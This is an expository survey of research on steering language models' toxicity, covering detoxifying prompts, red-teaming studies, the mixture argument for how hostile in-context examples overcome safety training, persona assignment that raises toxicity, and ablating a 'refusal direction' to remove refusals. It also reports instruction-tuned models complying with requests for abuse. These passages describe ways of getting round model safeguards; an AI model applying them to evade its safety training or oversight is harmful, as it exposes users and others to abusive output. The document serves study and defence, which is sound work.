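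Researchers now often just ask the model to avoid hostile text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses ten instructions from earlier work, several of which list things the model must not write. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) tried prompts ranging from a single sentence to a set of strict rules and kept the one that gave the lowest toxicity while the text stayed coherent. That prompt, a long one that forbids slurs, threats and profanity "regardless of how the input text begins", is the study's baseline for testing a new method. Prohibitions evidently work better than Schick and colleagues expected, at least with newer models.

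A prompt can also describe a pleasant writer and say little about hostility. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes one such prompt, a set of fourteen sample conversations that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Two of the researchers wrote this "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, which is about 4,600 words long, without tuning it on any test. The assistant in the conversations is always polite and accurate, but it is never shown refusing a request.

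Askell and colleagues measured the prompt's effect with 500 toxic and 500 harmless openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Without the prompt, average toxicity rose with model size. The prompt reduced toxicity after harmless openings. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large only at about 12 billion weights. In smaller models, the prompt raised the highest of the 25 toxicity scores after toxic openings. They plot these effects without giving percentages, and acknowledge that filtering or fine-tuning can reduce toxicity much more.

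It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the fourteen conversations. The test gave the prompted models each opening as part of a user's request to complete the sentence with something non-toxic, and it began the assistant's reply with a promise of a harmless completion. The models without the prompt received only the opening. Both an instruction and a friendly character therefore influenced the prompted models' output. When the models went on to write the user's next message, it was typically a cheerful thank-you. These messages lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt did, so Askell and colleagues blocked them.

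Lin and colleagues designed a shorter prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample questions with friendly, well-organized answers. In one, a user wants revenge on a friend, and the assistant explains what is wrong with that and suggests something better. ChatGPT graded the safety of the models' answers to 200 malicious or provocative requests from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a simple question-and-answer format and 4.29 with URIAL. Five more examples raised the score to 4.97, although every other quality got slightly worse. Llama 2 70B went from 1.50 to 4.96. The official chat versions of both models scored 5.00.

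Given a general description of a responsible assistant and one harmless example answer, about renewable energy, the 70B model scored 4.88 and gave safe answers to nearly all of the requests. As with the fourteen conversations, the prompt did not need to include a refusal. This is unsurprising on the many-writers view, since the training data contains plenty of evidence about how a polite, responsible adviser reacts to a request for help with a crime.

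Lin and colleagues also looked at why such a short prompt is enough. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were often stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the idea that the chat model's additional training is superficial.

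That conclusion seems too strong, because at every step the base model was given everything the chat model had already written. Once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but", any competent model can easily predict a refusal. The few tokens where the two models' predictions differ may include the one that determines whether the answer helps or refuses. The comparison better supports the narrower conclusion that a prompt which gets the first few words of an answer right will get much of the rest right too.

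### What less hostile text costs

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) show in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that things can go wrong even when detoxification appears to succeed. They tried removing toxic documents from the training data of a base model with 1.4 billion weights, filtering its output with a classifier, and using PPLM. Combining the strictest training-data filter with output filtering reduced the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.08 after toxic openings and from 0.44 to 0.01 after harmless ones.

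The strict training filter removed 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text only about as well as a model a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but afterwards it predicted text about the women less well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern and traced it to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Mentions of minorities and features of African-American English often occur in text labelled toxic in that data, so a model steered by such a classifier learns to avoid both.

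Toxicity scores also became less meaningful after strong detoxification, as human raters then judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which had also caused false alarms in Jigsaw's early tests.

These side effects come from filtering and classifiers, and Welbl and colleagues did not test prompts. A prompt doesn't directly inherit a classifier's mistakes, but the model may have learned similar associations from the web. Self-debiasing provides a hint of this. Schick and colleagues also tried it on three models of another type, using pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are. It reduced the overall preference for stereotypes in all three models but increased the preference for stereotypes about sexual orientation in each one. They suspect that their wording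 was a poor fit for those sentence pairs. A toxicity score alone cannot show whether prompts for clean text make a model avoid writing about minorities.

### The two directions compared

Wang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison because they also prompted their five base models with URIAL. On relevance, the most useful of their five grades here, an answer that fully obeys a harmful request gets 5, and a refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1.

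| Base model | URIAL | Bare question | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.52 | 3.93 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.32 | 3.70 | 4.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.22 | 3.55 | 4.22 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.57 | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| InternLM 7B | 3.02 | 3.25 | 4.30 |

Their average score across all five qualities would be misleading here, because a polite refusal is clear and contains no factual errors. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B refused or avoided nearly everything and still averaged 3.29, higher than the 3.13 it got when it answered bare questions badly.

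The models started closer to obeying than to refusing, which left more room to move them toward refusal. Relative to the room available, harmful examples moved Llama 2 70B 46% of the way to full obedience, and URIAL moved it 91% of the way to full refusal. The 13B version was similar, while Llama 2 7B moved 48% of the way in both directions. Unlike the larger Llamas, the two models from other developers moved further toward obeying than toward refusing. InternLM 7B moved 60% of the way toward obeying and 10% toward refusing, and Baichuan2 7B moved 70% and 23%, respectively.

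Neither direction is easier in general. Harmful examples worked on all five models, whereas URIAL worked very well on the two largest, moderately on one and poorly on two. The comparison is less even than it looks, because Wang and colleagues designed their examples for this kind of question, while Lin and colleagues designed URIAL to make a good all-round assistant. Still, a developer who tested URIAL only on Llama 2 70B would have badly misjudged how well it works on InternLM. A better comparison would run the same openings under neutral, hostile and clean system prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) does this with about 1,200 toxic openings, though on reasoning and instruction-tuned models.

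In all of these comparisons, one side wrote the whole prompt. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested what happens when someone else can add to it. They recruited 324 people to try to make models behave badly in conversation, and collected nearly 39,000 attempts. Some models were given the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, or were trained further to imitate its effect. The baseline models were given only one sample conversation, so that they would reply in turn.

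The full prompt did not make models significantly harder to push into harmful answers at any of three sizes up to 52 billion weights. Ganguli and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier toxicity results from the same company. Differences between the tests probably explain the contradiction. In the toxicity test, 4,600 words showing good behaviour came before an opening of about 12 tokens. In the conversations, people could see what the model had just written, try another approach, and choose the more harmful of two replies at each turn.

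## Is there any output that no prompt can reach?

When a prompt fails, as URIAL largely did on InternLM 7B, a different one might have worked. Trying a few prompts can't rule that out, so some researchers have asked which outputs any prompt could produce. Short prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of possible outputs, but nearly all the others are gibberish. A suitable prompt probably exists for most text that someone might want, although finding it may be hard.

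### Reachable sets

The terms in this research come from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a fixed piece of text, such as half a sentence from Wikipedia, and lets the user put any prompt in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one prompt produces. A model is controllable if its reachable set contains every possible output, whatever the fixed text.

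Counting shows that no model is controllable in this sense with short prompts. Bhargava and colleagues have the model always choose the most likely token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. Falcon 7B, one of the models they tested, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536 times as many outputs of 11 tokens as prompts of 10. Prompts of up to 10 tokens must therefore miss more than 99.99% of those outputs. If the program samples at random instead, every token has a non-zero probability at each step, so any prompt can produce any output, however rarely, and the definition becomes too easy to meet.

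Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, avoid both problems by changing the definition of controllability. They consider only meaningful sentences, roughly those that someone could have posted on the internet. They call a model controllable if each of these sentences has some starting text that makes the model produce it almost certainly. They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but their argument depends on postulating that some input leads to each meaningful sentence, which comes close to assuming the answer.

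### How often a short prompt is enough

Bhargava and colleagues tested the simplest case, a single next token, on Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. When the target was the token that came next in the article, they found a prompt more than 97% of the time. When it was one of the 75 tokens that were most likely without a prompt, they succeeded at least 85% of the time.

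They also chose target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, with equal probability, so some made no sense in the passage. For Falcon 7B, they found prompts that produced 46% of these targets. Among those, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones did, and a prompt of four or fewer tokens sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that an output is unreachable. The other 54% may also be reachable, since the search could have missed prompts that work.

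Showing that an output is unreachable takes a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network that passes information between tokens. The fixed text may push the layer's result partly away from the desired one. Each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount of this unwanted push, and the limit depends on the layer's weights and the size of the numbers that represent the tokens. If the unwanted push is greater than this limit times the number of prompt tokens, no prompt of that length can produce the desired result. Longer prompts can cancel more, so the proof rules out fewer results as the prompt grows. The proof does not cover a full model, which has many such layers with other computations in between.

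Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, cover the whole stack, but for a different kind of input. A typical transformer block rescales its input to a standard size, computes something from the rescaled version and adds the result to the original input. The added part has a maximum size, however large the original input is. Jiang and Haghtalab combine this limit with a standard fixed-point theorem to prove that, for any chosen result, some input to the block produces it. Since this holds for each block, it also holds for the whole stack.

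The inputs in this proof are arbitrary lists of numbers, but a typed prompt can use only the fixed lists that represent tokens in the vocabulary. The proof also doesn't apply to text that a model writes one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate the result by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The article was published years after GPT-2 was trained, so the information must have come from the input.

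The same can happen with ordinary prompts. A request to repeat a sentence will often produce it, but whoever writes the request already has the sentence. For safety, it matters more whether a prompt can bring out a kind of behaviour, such as hostility, without containing the words of the output.

### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a prompt can do this for any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They start from the many-writers view and sort the writers into two groups, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The probability of any text is then

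P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here P₋ is the harmful component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the harmful component's weight before the model has read anything. A prompt changes the weights according to how well each component predicts it:

odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose the harmful component starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and each in-context example of hostile text is ten times as probable under it as under the other component. Each example then multiplies the odds of the harmful component by ten, so three examples raise them from 1:999 to 1,000:999, a weight of about 50%. If safety training had first cut the weight to one in a million, it would take six examples to reach about 50%.

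| Hostile examples in the prompt | Harmful weight, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Harmful weight, starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99% |

Each time training makes the harmful component a thousand times rarer, an attacker needs only three more examples to reach it. The number needed stays finite unless the component's weight is exactly zero. The weight also rises suddenly as examples are added. A developer who tested the safer model with four examples would see a harmful weight of 1% and might think the model safe, but four more examples would raise the weight to 99%.

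The theorem is a general version of this calculation. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and measure prompts in sentences. To bring the model's average score within ε of the harmful component's level, it is enough to have a prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The number β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. Each sentence typical of the harmful component multiplies the odds by about e^β. In the example above, β would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

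Wolf and colleagues also calculate how much some common defences lengthen the prompt needed to guarantee success. With a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies become evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to outweigh those too. Generating n replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds (1/β) × ln n to the required length. In the example, picking the best of 1,000 replies would add three hostile examples, the same as making the harmful component a thousand times rarer.

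They tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, mainly with the trait of agreeableness. No one can take the components out of a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋. They estimated that the switch should take about three sentences, based on how the chat model's predictions moved towards the copy's, and the model's behaviour did change after about that many. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

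In their experiments on two traits, plausible values of α ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion, and β was at least 5. A single sentence would then multiply the odds by about 150 or more, so a short prompt would overcome even these tiny weights.

The estimate of β was about five times smaller for the base model than for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so the two effects could cancel out. If training cut the weight of bad behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised the effect of each example from tenfold to a hundredfold, three examples would still be enough. The evidence for this is weak, since it covers only two traits in one family of models, measured with stand-ins.

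### Does a real model divide up this way?

The mixture formula by itself assumes very little, because any distribution over text can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part. The theorem's stronger assumptions are that the harmful component behaves badly after every prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets, so that each new sentence adds evidence about which one produced it.

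A well-trained assistant might not satisfy these assumptions. Suppose its well-behaved component allows for abusive users and answers them politely. An abusive user message is then about equally probable under both components, so it barely changes the odds between them. Only text that looks like the assistant's own would be strong evidence about how the assistant behaves.

Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent text with a trait and text with its opposite in separate clusters. This fits their view that a model has separate components, but a model without them would also need to represent the difference to predict such text well.

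### Do in-context examples add up like evidence?

The theorem also assumes that the model updates its weights according to Bayes' rule, which researchers can test. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models start with biased expectations about random events but update on examples much as the rule prescribes. Most of their errors came from those initial expectations. They also tended to ignore explicit statements of how an event was biased and rely on the examples instead, which suggests that showing a model a behaviour can work better than describing it.

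Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how a model's predictions improve with more examples. They tested it on small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. When fitted to whole curves, however, the alternatives did slightly better. A good fit is therefore only modest evidence that the models actually follow Bayes' rule.

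They also fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make it harder to learn from examples. As in the worked example, the behaviour takes more prompting to produce after training but can still be reached. In the small models, enough fine-tuning could suppress an unwanted source even when the prompt contained examples of it, though larger models needed more. Training can therefore do more than lower a source's starting probability, at least in a toy setting.

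Other results fit Bayes' rule less well. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave models choice tasks from psychology and found that the models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices, although Bayes' rule gives no reason for this framing to matter. *AutoElicit* (2024) also summarizes work concluding that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian.

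For the mixture argument, it matters less whether the updating is exactly Bayesian than whether evidence keeps accumulating. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The log of the odds that the model would answer in character followed

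log odds = b + c × Nᵈ

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting odds, and d is less than 1. Each further example therefore adds less than the one before, whereas in the worked example every one adds the same amount. The switch to the persona was still sudden, and the formula predicted the number of examples it would take with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues had deliberately chosen behaviours that they expected the model to pick up almost completely within 128 examples, so the result doesn't show that every behaviour can be brought out like this.

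### Length, discovery and filters

Diminishing returns make the length of the prompt much more important. Suppose again that three examples are enough to bring out a component with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and that training lowers the weight to 1 in 10³⁰. If every example counts equally, 30 are enough. With d at 0.5 it takes 300, and with d at 0.25 it takes 30,000. A limit on prompt length gives almost no protection if every example counts equally, but it may give a lot if d is 0.25. Bigelow and colleagues' results therefore make the theorem matter less in practice, even though the odds still rise without limit.

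An attacker also has to find the prompt. Miehling and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't help with this, and they are partly right, because the proof uses text drawn from the harmful component, which no one can access separately. But Wolf and colleagues also prove that, under a further assumption, most sufficiently long passages of such text would work, so an attacker wouldn't need to find one rare string. The success of the disagreeable stand-in suggests that an approximation of such text can be good enough. Jiang and Haghtalab's result is much less help to an attacker, because they prove only that an input exists and acknowledge that finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

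The theorem applies to the model, not the whole deployed system. Picking the best of n replies only makes a bad reply harder to get, because the system must still show one of them, and with a strong enough prompt all n will be bad. A filter can withhold every reply, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Soatto and colleagues likewise propose safeguards that stop a conversation from entering unwanted territory, much as a robot's route planner avoids obstacles. These safeguards work only if they can recognize harmful text. Conditional pretraining, which means pretraining on text with labels that describe it, is another way to avoid the theorem's argument. Castillo and colleagues use it to make the components' weights depend less on whoever writes the context.

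### Getting the output one asks for

Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of tokens as a prompt, including nonsense. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary requests work. They began conversations in many different ways, sampled requests from a fixed set, and recorded which outputs appeared. They estimated the controllable set as the outputs they could get from every sampled opening.

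In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three small instruction-tuned models for stories with a given formality from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model whether its story was too formal or too informal. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B did, but SmolLM3 3B still did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a value at random. Cheng and colleagues had checked that the requested values were reachable with some input, so the failures show that the models respond poorly to this kind of request. This is compatible with the high success rates that Bhargava and colleagues found.

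The method also comes with a guarantee. If there are N possible outcomes, the number of samples needed from each opening is at least N and at least

ln(δ/N) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With this many samples, the chance of missing any outcome that occurs with probability p or more is at most δ. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both at 5%, 104 samples are enough. Safety tests need a much smaller p. If an unsafe reply occurs once in a million replies, a tester needs about 3.7 million samples to be 95% sure of seeing it. The guarantee also covers only prompts drawn from the tester's chosen set, and an attacker can write others.

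## Does instruction tuning make a model harder to steer toward harm?

Instruction tuning makes a model much less likely to write hostile text by default. It also makes the model better at doing what people ask, which includes writing hostile text unless training has taught it to refuse.

A model's default behavior is easier to measure than how hard the model is to steer toward harm. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* gave harmless and toxic half-sentences to the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models and scored the continuations with Perspective API.

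| Model and prompts | Toxicity probability, base | Toxicity probability, tuned | Expected maximum toxicity, base | Expected maximum toxicity, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | 20.3% | 2.6% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, harmless | 21.7% | 4.7% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic | 98.8% | 62.8% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, toxic | 99.5% | 79.3% | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The study defines toxicity probability as the average toxicity score of the outputs, and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach. Those definitions can't both be right, because an average of 0.99 would exceed a maximum of 0.84. The numbers make sense under the usual definitions, in which 20.3% is the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

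Instruction tuning cut Llama's share of toxic continuations from about 0.9% to 0.1% after harmless prompts and from about 16% to 4% after toxic ones, assuming that each model wrote the usual 25 continuations per prompt and that all prompts of a kind were equally risky. The tuned models still wrote at least one toxic continuation for most toxic prompts. One response completed the insult in the prompt and then declined to engage with that kind of language.

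Tuned models rarely produce hostile text in response to everyday requests. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured the toxicity of GPT-4's answers to 52,002 such requests, and only 13 answers scored above 0.5. The requests that led to those answers either asked for something abusive, such as an aggressive conversation, or were about rude words. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also reports low toxicity for most models, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones.

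### Obedience in both directions

A low rate of harmful output by default doesn't show that a model resists being steered toward harm. The clearest evidence is from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, then used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked answers more likely.

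Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, or with an instruction to be as biased as possible. These are the average toxicity scores for the largest models, with 175 billion weights:

| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
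| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no instruction, InstructGPT was no better, and with the biased instruction it was much worse. The gap between the toxicity scores under the respectful and biased instructions was 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT, and 0.03 and 0.31 for the versions with 6 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on the gap at either size, so most of the change came from reinforcement learning.

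A base model treats an instruction as more text, which may be weak evidence about what comes next. Training on requests followed by obedient answers makes instructions strong evidence. Suppose a hostile reply has a 1% chance with no instruction. If a request for hostility doubles the odds, the chance rises to only 2%. If it multiplies the odds by 1,000, the chance rises to 91%, and an equally effective request for courtesy would cut the chance from 1% to 0.001%.

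Instruction tuning covers so many kinds of request that the model learns to follow instructions in general. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French, although its training data was almost entirely English. It also followed harmful instructions, such as requests for abuse, because OpenAI had not trained it to treat them differently. Ouyang and colleagues say they put helpfulness first in the training data. They call the model's compliance with harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation, and warn that models that follow instructions better are also easier to misuse.

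Later models learned to refuse some requests but could still comply when asked for toxic text. When Zhang and colleagues asked for insults in 20 ways, GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the time and the newer GPT-4 answered every time. The average toxicity score was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 refused to write insults about identifiable groups, such as gay people. Its other insults could be playful (one was a string of words beginning with "b"), so a high toxicity score here doesn't necessarily mean much harm.

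### Training against attackers

Anthropic trained some of its early models to avoid harmful answers. In the red-teaming experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, a long prompt showing good behaviour failed to protect base models. Two other groups of models in the experiment relied on a preference model, a separate model that scored replies for harmlessness and helpfulness. To teach it to judge harmlessness, Ganguli and colleagues trained it on the attackers' choices between replies from the largest prompted model.

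With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model chose the two least harmful to show the attacker. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, training changed the model's weights so that its replies would get high scores from the preference model. The attackers didn't know which kind of model they were talking to. They made the following numbers of attempts:

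| Model size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Ganguli and colleagues had attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4. They also scored each reply with the preference model and used the worst reply's score for the whole conversation. On the preference model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest was as hard to attack as the models that used rejection sampling. The other three types of model showed no trend with size. On the attackers' ratings, no type became clearly harder or easier to attack with size.

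The evidence that RLHF works better in larger models is fairly weak. The preference model's scores are partly circular, because RLHF trained the models to score highly on it. The attackers' ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. When three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, their agreement with each other and the attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

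Rejection sampling protected models best on both measures, but often by making them evasive. Both methods still let through many harmful replies. The researchers also found an attack that exploited the RLHF models' helpfulness and was missing from the crowdworkers' data. When asked to play a malevolent character, the models would write offensive text.

### Personas

A developer can also assign the model a persona in the system prompt. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5, including dictators, journalists, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". They asked the model about more than 100 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions, mostly by asking it to say something bad about them. For each persona and subject, they took the highest toxicity score from five attempts. They also had the personas complete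 half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Persona | Hostile requests answered | Toxicity, hostile requests | Toxicity, half-sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Dictators, on average | 86% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Businesspeople, on average | 52% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The study's headline result, toxicity up to six times the default, came from personas like "a bad person". Much of the danger came from personas making the model refuse less often. Even with businessperson personas, the model answered four times as many hostile requests as it did with no persona. Toxicity also depended on the request. With dictator personas, the model was much more toxic than the default when asked to say something bad, but only slightly more toxic when completing half-sentences.

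Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in GPT-4 later that year. Its answers to the requests for insults had an average toxicity of 0.54 with no persona, 0.39 with randomly chosen roles and 0.58 with foul-mouthed characters from film and television. They concluded that the content of the request matters more than the role. GPT-4 answered every request for an insult even without a persona, so a persona had no refusals to remove, which partly reconciles the two studies. The GPT-4 test was small, with only five roles of each kind.

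Newer work on personas often measures something other than hostile writing. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic personas, and consistently scored low on care and fairness. These models can evidently still take on a nasty character, but a questionnaire is weak evidence of how hostile their writing would be.

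*Persona Non Grata* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in which the method of assigning a persona determined whether the model refused. The model refused to help with plagiarism when the system prompt gave it one prosocial persona, but helped when the same persona was produced by activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it writes. With another persona, the model refused under steering and helped under the system prompt. These selected examples don't give rates, but they show that a persona can be safe under one method and unsafe under another. The sixfold increase is for a model from March 2023 and may not apply to current ones.

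### Do base models refuse?

Base models already refuse some harmful instructions, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs Refuse Too*, 2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They presented each instruction as a user's message to an assistant, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions.

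Kissane and colleagues then tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They averaged a model's internal state over 32 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones. The result is a list of numbers called a refusal direction. Adding it to the model's state should cause refusals. To prevent them, the experimenter removes the part of the state that lies along the direction:

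new state = state − (state · r) × r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how much of that direction the state contains.

Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful instructions. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two families, later training seems to strengthen a mechanism the base model already has.

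LLaMA 1 was different. Its base version refused about half of the harmful instructions. These refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version's included long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still caused refusals, but with the base model's direction, the output was often a statement that the model didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, and the base model's direction also failed to remove the chat version's refusals.

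Commenters on the post suspected that the newer base models had learned to refuse from their training data. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release may contain its refusals, and Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data. This could explain why those models refuse so much like chatbots, but not why LLaMA 1 refuses, since nearly all of its data is older than ChatGPT. Kissane also tested Pythia 12B, another older base model, and it refused 13% of the instructions. Pythia refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence.

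One commenter pointed out that assistants often refuse harmful instructions, so a good predictor of text would predict refusals. Another added that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". Both comments reflect the many-writers view, which fits URIAL's success.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference between base and tuned models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model and 98% after instruction tuning. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction cut its refusals to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. By contrast, a direction that represents whether a statement is true worked about equally well whether it came from the base or the tuned model. Du and colleagues conclude that later training preserves how the model represents truth but changes how it represents refusal.

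However, the base model's refusal direction may have been a poor estimate. Removing it from the base model reduced refusals only from 21% to 17%. In a model that rarely refuses, a direction estimated by comparing harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter. Across these results, base models sometimes refuse, and later training makes refusal much more common. That training seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in some models and build a new one in others.

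### Is the difference only style?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. The hypothesis comes from the LIMA study, which an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024) summarizes. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, a Llama model gave answers that people judged equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

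Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They froze all of a base model except its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then trained that layer to match the chat model's probabilities. The layer cannot change how the model relates one part of a text to another, so Chen and colleagues call whatever it learns superficial. These are their results for Llama 2 7B:

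| Version | Toxicity | Harm score | Maths problems solved | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.77 | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with URIAL | 0.00 | 1.29 | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base with LIMA-style tuning | 0.86 | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base with new final layer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Official chat version | 0.00 | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

The new final layer made the model as safe as the chat version on these tests. Since the earlier layers had not changed, the base model's internal state must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. This is the best evidence that learning to refuse a plain harmful request is superficial. Even a superficial change can involve many weights, though, as the final layer of Llama 2 7B has about 130 million.

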